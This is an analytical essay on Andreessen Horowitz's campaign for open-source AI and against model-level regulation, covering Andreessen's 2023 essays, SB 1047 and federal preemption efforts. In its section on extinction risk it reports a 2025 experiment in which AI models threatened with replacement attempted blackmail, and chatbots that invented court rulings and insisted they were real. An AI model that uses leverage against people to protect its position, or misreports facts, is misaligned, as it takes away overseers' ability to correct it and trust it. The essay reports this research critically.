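# Andreessen Horowitz's advocacy for open-source AI and the "Little Tech" agenda

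## The firm, open models and Marc Andreessen's essays of 2023

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Californian venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. Since 2023 it has also campaigned on AI law, arguing that governments should not regulate how models are built, but should protect open models and punish people who use AI to do harm.

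The firm has a financial interest in the outcome. TIME, citing The Information, reported that a16z backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. It bought shares in OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, and in December 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral, a French company that gives many of its models away. Since 2008, Andreessen has sat on the board of Meta, a major publisher of open models in 2023. a16z therefore gains if AI companies face few rules, but it is less clear whether it gains when open models beat closed ones.

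Closed and open models differ in who controls the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can refuse a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Open-source AI, strictly defined, also requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system, but a16z uses the term loosely to include open-weight models. Nobody can recall released weights, because every download is a complete working copy. Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, when someone posted them on a public file-sharing network soon after the company offered them to approved researchers.

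That spring several prominent people asked for controls on the models themselves. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft proposed licences for such models and for the data centres that run them. Such licences are model-level restrictions, meaning legal limits on developing or releasing a model rather than on how people use it. Andreessen said he wrote "Why AI will save the world" because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

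### "Why AI Will Save the World"

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, Andreessen (2023) begins by arguing that smarter people do better in almost every domain, from job performance to physical health, and that intelligence applied to science and technology lifted humanity out of subsistence farming. He argues that AI lets people add to their own intelligence, and predicts that every child will have an AI tutor, every scientist an AI collaborator and every political leader an AI adviser. He calls the spread of AI a "moral obligation".

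Andreessen's step from people to tools is doubtful. Clever people tend to be healthier, but this does not show that people with clever software will be healthier too. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who published notes on Andreessen's text, also points out that Andreessen's list of what intelligence has built leaves out weapons.

Andreessen then explains who wants regulation with the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. Devout reformers supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it because the law had removed their legal competitors. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if licences shut out startups and open-source projects. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right, and that the result is regulatory capture,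 in which established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers hoped would shrink the largest American banks, though those banks are now much larger.

This warning is reasonable. A licence that costs a large company very little can put a startup out of business, and in May 2023 two of the leading companies were asking for licences. But how much a law protects incumbents depends on how legislators write it, and Andreessen does not mention that OpenAI's own proposal that month exempted companies and open-source projects below a capability threshold. His banking example is also weak, because the banks' growth shows that the law failed to shrink them, but not whether they captured it. Andreessen's own motives are open to suspicion too, since, as Jacobs remarks, he earns more the more AI succeeds. Andreessen concedes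 that attacking motives is not enough, and he goes on to discuss five feared risks.

### Would AI want to kill anyone?

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will cause human extinction a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them that way, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, so it will never want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster will. He also objects that people who expect disaster offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. Much of the rest of his answer is about the people who hold this fear, some of whom he regards as paid alarmists and many as members of an apocalyptic cult.

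Critics disputed the inference that AI has no goals because it is not alive. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, argues that it packs many questionable assumptions into one short sentence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had already made a more detailed opposing case, which does not depend on software being alive or hating anyone. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarised it, people give AI systems goals, and money, political power and social influence are useful for many goals, so a system with a harmless assignment may pursue them and come into conflict with human interests. Evolution may also play a part, because systems that succeed in spreading themselves will become more numerous, whatever their makers intended.

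Andreessen's remaining premise is that people control the machines. Even if an AI system pursues subgoals, he could argue that its owners would notice and switch it off. Bengio doubts this enough to recommend slowing development, and he considers agents, systems that pursue goals and take actions in the world, especially risky. Jacobs gives a more ordinary example of how owning a system differs from controlling it. Chatbots invented court rulings and then insisted the rulings were real, though nobody designed them to do so.

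The complaint about testability was fair in 2023, when most of the case for catastrophic risk rested on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published the same month as Andreessen's essay, Bengio wrote that he would really like someone to convince him not to worry. Parts of his argument have since become testable. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Many attempted blackmail. This artificial setting is far from extinction, and the result does not establish how likely extinction is. But it does show that a system can act against people to protect its position without being alive, which the toaster argument was supposed to rule out. Andreessen's better question, how anyone would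 know that a danger zone was near, still needs an answer.

### The other four risks and the plan

Andreessen answers the second fear, that AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, by pointing to the history of social media. He accepts that some content must be off limits, but says that once a system for restricting speech exists, officials and pressure groups keep demanding that it cover more. He thinks the stakes are higher for AI than they were for social media because AI may become the "control layer" for everything. He mistakenly treats "AI alignment" as a newer term for worries about social harm, when researchers worried about extinction had already been using it for years. His argument is about who would hold the power to restrict speech, and he does not settle whether the harms are real.

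On jobs, Andreessen relies on standard economics. He argues that when machines raise productivity, prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers at higher wages, since employers pay according to what a worker adds. The opposing belief, that an economy contains a fixed amount of work and so any work done by machines is lost to workers, is known as the "lump of labour" fallacy. If AI replaced all existing human labour, he argues, prices would drop to almost nothing and a new wave of demand would create new jobs.

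The mechanism is real and describes much of the past two centuries, but it depends on people remaining the better or cheaper choice for some of the new work. Andreessen considers the possibility that AI takes the new jobs too, and replies only that the cycle would repeat. If a machine can do any new task for a dollar an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, and Andreessen's own principle about wages then implies lower wages.

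Andreessen responds to concerns about inequality by arguing that owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models, and the makers of AI already offer it free or at low cost. He blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks government keeps new technology out. This is a good argument that most people will have access to AI, but a weaker one about income inequality, since everyone in a country can own a cheap phone while a few people own most of the shares.

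Andreessen accepts only the fifth risk, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and his response to it became the basis of the firm's later lobbying. He argues that only a totalitarian state could stop AI, because it consists of mathematics and code, free courses teach it and open-source versions spread daily. He therefore wants governments to enforce existing law, since hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes and he knows of no proposed misuse that is legal. He also wants them to use AI for defence, for instance in cybersecurity and biology, and suggests that cryptographic signatures could let people prove that a video is genuine.

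Criminal law works best against people who fear prosecution and against harms that a court can deal with afterwards. It does much less to stop a rare attacker who expects to die, or an attack that kills thousands before any trial. Andreessen recognises this limit, so he also calls for defence, but he gives no reason to think defenders will keep pace with attackers in every field. Evidence on how much openness adds to the danger came later.

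Andreessen ends by arguing that large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, without government protection from competitors, and that startups should have the same freedom and no government assistance. He wants open-source AI to face "no regulatory barriers" because it competes with companies and lets students everywhere learn. He also calls for governments and private firms to work together on defensive uses, and for the West to win a race for AI dominance against China, whose ruling party, he says, sees the technology as a means of controlling its population.

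Andreessen treats the large companies rather favorably, calling them "jewels of modern capitalism". The firm drew a sharper contrast between startups and incumbents the following year in its Little Tech Agenda. His last two aims for American AI, free proliferation of open models and beating China, are also in unresolved tension. People in China can download an American company's open-weight model as easily as Americans can, so free proliferation also gives the technology to the rival he wants to beat. It could also spread American technology and influence, and he does want American AI to dominate inside China, but he never connects the two aims in this essay.

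### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published in October, extends Andreessen's case from AI to technology in general. Most of its many declarations begin "We believe". He argues that economic growth has three possible sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and so considers advancing technology one of the most virtuous things a person can do.

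Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cost lives, because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He calls letting people die for want of an AI that someone prevented "a form of murder". He says his enemies are ideas, not people, and lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. He calls the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its safety is reasonably clear, "deeply immoral" and blames it for holding back nuclear power. He also counts regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies, which is the manifesto's main link to the June essay. The manifesto does not mention open-source AI, which was prominent in that essay.

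The claim about murder turns a disagreement about policy into an accusation. Its premise is sound, because if a working treatment arrives a year late, some people die who would have lived. But a regulator has to weigh those deaths against any that a hasty release would cause, and Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay. By his reasoning, rushing out an AI system that killed people would also be murder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) made a related objection, citing the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was then in the news, as an example of growth without ethics or risk management. The comparison is loose, since the charge was fraud. (Andreessen had himself listed Bankman-Fried among the former donors to the AI risk "cult".) Still, risk management is ordinary practice in banks and hospitals, so it is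 odd that Andreessen lists it among things hostile to life.

Andreessen describes his creed as a material philosophy, not a political one, and denies that he is a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto supports Meyer on politics, since it names socialism, statism and central planning as enemies. Andreessen has a stronger defence against the charge of utopianism, because he says he takes people as they are and expects change at the margin, though he also hopes to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" and sees room for 50 billion people.

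Some readers accepted the whole manifesto. *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, from Faster, Please!, finds nothing in it to disagree with. The best support for that enthusiasm is a finding Andreessen takes from the economist William Nordhaus, that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces and everyone else gets the rest. If that is right, what benefits an investor often benefits the public too. But the figure is an average, so it cannot show that a particular AI system does more good than harm.

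The firm has not disowned the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 discussion, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Andreessen has become more cautious about how quickly change will come. In a16z's April interview *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change too quickly in a messy world of 8 billion people. Two months later, in conversation with Girishankar in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he still ranked regulation, policy choices and infrastructure ahead of technical limits as obstacles.

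### The evidence to the House of Lords

Open models were again prominent in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, which the firm submitted to a House of Lords committee inquiry in 2023. The submission argues that without open models, academics could not take a meaningful part in developing leading language models, because training one takes more computing power than a university can afford. This argument is stronger than any about open models in the two essays. The submission also repeats the point about China, with Britain in place of America, arguing that heavy regulation would risk ceding Western leadership to Beijing.

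Other organisations also made the case for openness. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held a hearing on open and closed models with witnesses from Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face, which both promote open AI. Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reported that the committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later urged the government to avoid limiting open-source development or excluding smaller companies. Her position was close to what a16z wanted, but several witnesses had pressed similar concerns, so it is weak evidence that a16z persuaded her.

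In the submission, a16z also told the committee that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can reliably follow how a model gets from its input to its output. The claim became notorious. If it had been true, developers could have inspected powerful models for dangerous tendencies before releasing them, which would have removed one of the main reasons for caution.

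Research in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside a model, contradicts that claim. Openness lets outsiders join this research, which is a real benefit, but someone who downloads a model's weights still has only a very long list of numbers. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team reported that its method for tracing a model's internal steps gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The same year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accuses the industry of pretending to know less about its products than it does, but it quotes that passage and agrees with Amodei that the network's inner workings are not understood.

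As of late 2026, researchers can identify many of the concepts a model represents and trace some of the steps behind particular answers. They still cannot fully explain why a leading model behaves as it does, or certify from its weights that it is safe.

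## 2024: the Little Tech Agenda, California's SB 1047 and the statement with Microsoft

In December 2023, two months after the manifesto, Ben Horowitz announced that a16z would start funding election candidates, which Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023) described as a first for the firm. Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, called the firm "non-partisan, one issue voters" and said it would back candidates who supported a future built on technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" important technologies. On AI, he wanted the law to govern how systems behave "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs (floating-point operations) are the individual calculations a computer performs, and regulators can count them to measure how much computation went into training a model. Two months later, a California senator introduced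 a bill that used this measure.

### The Little Tech Agenda

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July, turned the pledge into a programme. Andreessen and Horowitz use "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to the large incumbents of "Big Tech". They argue that America led the twentieth century because its technology, economy and military strengthened one another. Technology powered the economy and the armed forces, economic growth paid for technology and the military, and military dominance kept foreign threats away. They see startups as the leaders of American technology, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX, so in their view a government that harms startups eventually weakens the country.

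They accuse incumbents of causing much of that harm. They write that successful companies begin as startups and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking rules that newcomers cannot cope with. Andreessen made the same argument about regulatory capture in his 2023 essay, but now the founders also offer a political remedy. They say startups lack the presence in Washington that big companies have, so a16z will fight for them. It will support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work in good faith with those in between, whatever their party or other views. Less than two weeks later, both founders endorsed Donald Trump. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024).

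The agenda contains little about AI and nothing about open models. Its one complaint about AI is that regulators are getting permission to hobble it as they hobbled blockchain. The other grievances concern banks that drop startups, defence contracts that favour incumbents, regulators who block acquisitions, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (gains on assets the owner has not yet sold). That tax was also the founders' chief example when they explained their support for Trump, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024).

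*The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) called the programme "just a VC wish list". Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, argued that each position follows from what the firm owns. It has invested in crypto, which it wants to regulate itself, and in AI startups, and it wants government to leave AI alone. He reported that a16z had by then put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, the crypto industry's main one. He also mocked the agenda's economic evidence, which is that American productivity growth is lower than before the 1970s. He observed that venture capitalists grew rich during the decades of slower growth and complained about stagnation only when their own portfolios came under threat.

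Karpf's best example is acquisitions. Andreessen and Horowitz accuse incumbents of trying to strangle startups "in the cradle", yet they also complain that regulators stop incumbents from buying startups. Such a sale pays the startup's investors even though it can harm competition by removing a rival. In their defense, the prospect of a sale may well persuade people to fund risky startups in the first place.

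The firm does not seem to have answered Karpf directly. Martin Casado, a partner who argued much of its case on AI, came closest in December 2024, when Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He thought investors should have a voice, but said he was tired of them leading the debate. In an essay about its political programme, a16z accused advocacy groups that want more regulation of self-interest too, applying Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers to them. Neither reply disputes Karpf's account of the firm's interests. But a self-interested firm can still be right about a particular bill, and the bill a16z fought hardest in 2024 was California's SB 1047.

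### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses passed an amended version at the end of August. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was meant to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; crimes on the same scale by an AI system acting with little human oversight; and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

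The duties applied only to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A fine-tuned version of a covered model, meaning one trained further on additional data, was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations, known as compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

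The bill defined the "developer" as whoever did the training or fine-tuning above those limits. It required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions. Before release, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It did not need a licence or other permission to train or release a model.

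The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

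### A startup with $2 million

Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A startup downloads them and spends $2 million fine-tuning the model to summarise medical records.

The startup has spent far less than $10 million, so it does not count as a developer under the bill and has no obligations. It needs no protocol, auditor or shutdown switch. The cloud provider that rents it computers would not have to check its identity either, because that duty applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Patients could still sue the startup for negligence, as they could without the bill.

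The company that trained the original model owes all the duties above. Its protocol must explain how its tests allow for later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. But it does not have to be able to switch off the startup's copy, because the shutdown duty covers only models that the developer controls. (The drafting is odd here. The bill lists fine-tuned copies as "derivatives" of a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the startup's version is, read literally, not even a derivative. This looks like a slip, and the original company would still have to test for such modifications.)

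This result mostly supports Wiener (2024). In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, he wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", and that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations. He was right about nearly all startups, but the bill would have treated a startup that spent over $100 million on training one model like any other developer.

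In a 14-page reply on 2 August, a16z (2024) claimed that this exception was common, and that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed this threshold". It cited many startups, including several in its own portfolio, that had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff and train more than one model.

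The firm also told Wiener that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way." This was not true of the final text, as the startup's case shows, but the firm was writing about an earlier draft. The California State Assembly's June analysis confirms that the fine-tuning threshold then had no dollar minimum. Even so, $2 million would have bought far too little computing to reach the threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $2 million pays for 2 × 10^24, a fifteenth of the amount required. The firm had a better point about the future, since a new state agency could have lowered the threshold after 2027. Wiener's August amendments addressed this by adding the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change, as *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains.

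The bill's likely effect on open releases is harder to determine. A company that publishes weights cannot supervise the people who use them, yet the bill required it to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives enabled a catastrophe. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a later a16z paper, objects to the duty to make a model's actions traceable to it. It quotes Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, who likened the duty to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The comparison is good, but the paper omits the bill's qualification that developers had to ensure this traceability only "to the extent reasonably possible".

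Even with that qualification, cautious lawyers might have advised a company to keep a powerful model closed, leaving the startup with nothing to fine-tune. Wiener did not address this indirect effect when he replied that startups were exempt. How much it matters depends on the model. The bill was meant to keep a model closed if strangers could cheaply turn it into a tool for mass killing, and a developer with sound tests had a good defence for publishing a model that could not be misused this way.

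### The campaign and the veto

*Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the firm's campaign, reports that a16z hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to lobby against SB 1047 and encouraged senior politicians to criticise it. The firm also set up a website opposing the bill, according to From the New World, a newsletter that also opposed it.

Some of a16z's claims were wrong. Lovely quotes its claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazardous purposes in the bill. The draft required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty, a passage a16z quoted in its August letter. The firm also warned in that letter that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to companies fine-tuning a covered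 model, and the makers of those three (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4) had trained them from scratch, so the count did not show that the bill would apply to anyone. Lovely adds that Casado eventually retracted the claim about the "black box" problem, which the firm had also made in a letter to President Biden.

a16z argued that the draft's shutdown duty exempted only derivatives outside the developer's control, so a company would have to be able to switch off every copy of its original model. Wiener said he had never intended this. The final text limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer", which left no basis for saying that a "kill switch" would end open releases.

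The firm's claim about criminal liability was more accurate. The draft required company officers to sign a statement about their model's risks under penalty of perjury, which created criminal liability, though only for people who knowingly lied. The more alarming claim, that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, came from Y Combinator. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the August amendments removed the criminal penalties and dropped a proposed new regulator. Wiener also made a misleading claim. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but the final text allowed penalties after a single death and court orders without any harm.

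The main disagreement was over when to regulate developers. In its letter, a16z objected to regulating them before they offer a product to the public, and repeated Andreessen's argument that the worst misuses are already crimes. Wiener wanted developers to take precautions before anyone committed such a crime. Better drafting could not have settled this, because even with every threshold and definition fixed, the bill would still have broken Horowitz's rule against regulating "math, FLOPs".

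Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

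Newsom does not mention a16z, startups or open models. Like the firm, he prefers to look at how people use AI and worries about curtailing innovation. But his main concern is that the thresholds would miss dangerous models, while a16z feared they would catch too many companies.

Governors do not always publish all their reasons, so a16z may still have influenced Newsom. Fortune called its campaign a "winning crusade", but the firm had many allies. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) noted that OpenAI opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, several other members of Congress and more than 140 startups organised by Y Combinator also opposed it. The firm may have influenced some of this opposition. Pelosi cited an article by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Lovely points out that a16z had invested in Li's company. None of this establishes that the firm changed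 Newsom's mind. The evidence that it influenced the August amendments is somewhat stronger, because they addressed several of its complaints within two weeks of its letter, although Y Combinator had also attacked the perjury clause. Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025.

### "AI for Startups"

On 1 November 2024, four months after accusing incumbents of shutting out newer companies, Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint policy statement with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) declares that Little Tech and Big Tech can work together and proposes policies that both support.

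The four executives want governments to regulate AI only if the benefits outweigh the costs, and to count unnecessary paperwork for startups among the costs. Few people would object to this in principle, but it is hard to apply to rare disasters. A rule that costs companies $10 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by two percentage points. For a $1 trillion disaster, a cut of one thousandth of a percentage point would be enough. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove their case. The executives put that burden on the regulator by saying that governments should act "only if" the benefits are greater.

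They also want laws against AI harm to focus on "the risk of bad actors misusing AI", the position Andreessen took in 2023. Such laws would miss one of the dangers SB 1047 addressed, an AI system that causes great damage while acting with little human supervision, since there may be no bad actor to punish.

They defend open models on the grounds that startups can use them for free and adapt them, and that outsiders can examine them for vulnerabilities. They ask regulators to protect open source and to let companies offer both open and proprietary models without favouring any one platform. This request is milder than Andreessen's "no regulatory barriers", and it suits Microsoft, which sells proprietary AI and rents startups the computers to run either kind of model.

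The "right to learn" is their answer to authors and publishers who object when developers train models on their work without permission. They argue that copyright should not stop machines from using data "to learn in the same way as people", and that facts should remain free even when they appear in a protected work. They are right that copyright does not protect facts. Their comparison with people is weaker, because a reader remembers parts of a book, whereas a developer copies millions of complete works and may then sell a product that competes with their authors. Microsoft and a16z both had a stake in the question, since The New York Times had been suing Microsoft and OpenAI over such copying since December 2023 and a16z was an OpenAI shareholder.

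The joint statement does not mention the licences Microsoft proposed in 2023. The signatories admit that their companies "might not agree on everything", so Microsoft may not have abandoned the idea. But the policies it endorsed are much closer to a16z's position than to Microsoft's earlier one. The company has since moved further in that direction. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led an open letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, which 235 companies signed.

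The change in a16z's position is harder to explain. In December 2023 Horowitz wrote that Big Tech companies were more interested in "regulatory capture and preserving their monopolies" than in a good technological future. The joint statement presents Microsoft as a benefactor, making investments that only a company of its size can afford and that give startups a platform to build on. The two positions are compatible if a16z objects only to incumbents that use government against their competitors, and Microsoft was no longer publicly asking for rules that startups feared. But the agenda also blamed incumbents for their overwhelming advantages in brand, customers and money. Microsoft had all of these in November 2024, and the statement contains no proposal to reduce them.

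## 2025 to 2026: the campaign for a single federal AI law

Newsom's veto stopped only California's bill. In 2025, state legislators across the country proposed more than 1,000 AI laws, and a16z asked Congress to preempt, or override, many of them with a federal law.

In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025), Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, proposed that Congress write any rules on how developers design and build models. States would continue to enforce their own laws on crime, civil rights and consumer protection, including against people who use AI to break them. Perault argued that because developers offer the same model everywhere, one state's rules on building it affect the whole country. He also repeated the firm's usual warning that startups can least afford the legal work.

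Two days later, Perault told Marketplace (2025) that the firm wanted federal law, too, to target misuse rather than development. If a16z got both policies it wanted, states could not regulate development and Congress would choose not to.

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues that Congress should set minimum rules and let states go further, because many legislatures working in parallel will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. This approach works well for rules whose effects stay inside a state, but less well for rules on building models. A developer that sells nationally may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and then nobody learns how the milder rules would have worked.

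### The constitutional argument

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional even if Congress does nothing. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts read this as also limiting the states, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

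The main obstacle to this argument is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate line for California or stop selling there, and they could pass some of the cost to customers. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI developers lack these choices. If a developer in Washington State publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop a company in New York from deploying them. It also cannot test for catastrophic risk in New York alone or raise the price of a free product.

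The point about leaving a state is strong for open models, but Perault and Ramaswamy exaggerate how many developers the laws would burden. They claim the state proposals would force every open-source model developer to comply, yet they also mention that New York's bill, the RAISE Act, had a threshold based on training costs. That threshold was $100 million, which very few open-source developers reach.

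They also say that the New York bill required only paperwork and contained no provision that strengthened protection against harmful AI. But in the same article they quote the bill's requirement for "appropriate safeguards" and warn that the bill could block the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A judge might find that the law's burdens outweigh those protections, but could hardly ignore them. Six of the nine justices in the pork case wanted to keep the *Pike* test, so a16z can still make its argument, though it would have to succeed where the pork producers failed.

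### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tied the ban to broadband funding and then proposed shortening it to five years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had co-sponsored the five-year version, turned against it because she thought it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as the Center for American Progress (2025) recounted. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

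Perault had given qualified support to a temporary moratorium in February, writing that it could establish a national approach while researchers gathered evidence, and that states could still regulate later. This made a16z an early supporter of a moratorium, but Perault took the idea from a bipartisan House task force.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that when Congress has preempted state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule, and that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field unless Congress also regulates private conduct there. The moratorium had no replacement rule. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* noted that twenty states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, which the federal proposal would have blocked without offering an alternative. The moratorium also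 went further than a16z's own principle, because the firm says states should police harmful uses of AI, and election deepfakes are one such use.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the moratorium, by adding it to the annual defence bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged the attempt unlikely to succeed, and Congress left the moratorium out.

President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened some states' broadband money and asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

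One ground the order gave for lawsuits was that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, an argument Perault and Ramaswamy had made three months earlier. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, was also advising the White House on AI. Neither fact shows that the firm helped write the order, though both are suggestive. Any lawyer attacking a state law with national effects would think of the Commerce Clause.

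The order did not deter many legislators. Nearly 300 had already signed a letter against curtailing state AI laws, The Daily Upside reported. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his June race for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

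### What California and New York enacted

A federal statute might override SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, and the RAISE Act, among other laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and not punish whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, the law requires no outside audit or shutdown switch and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

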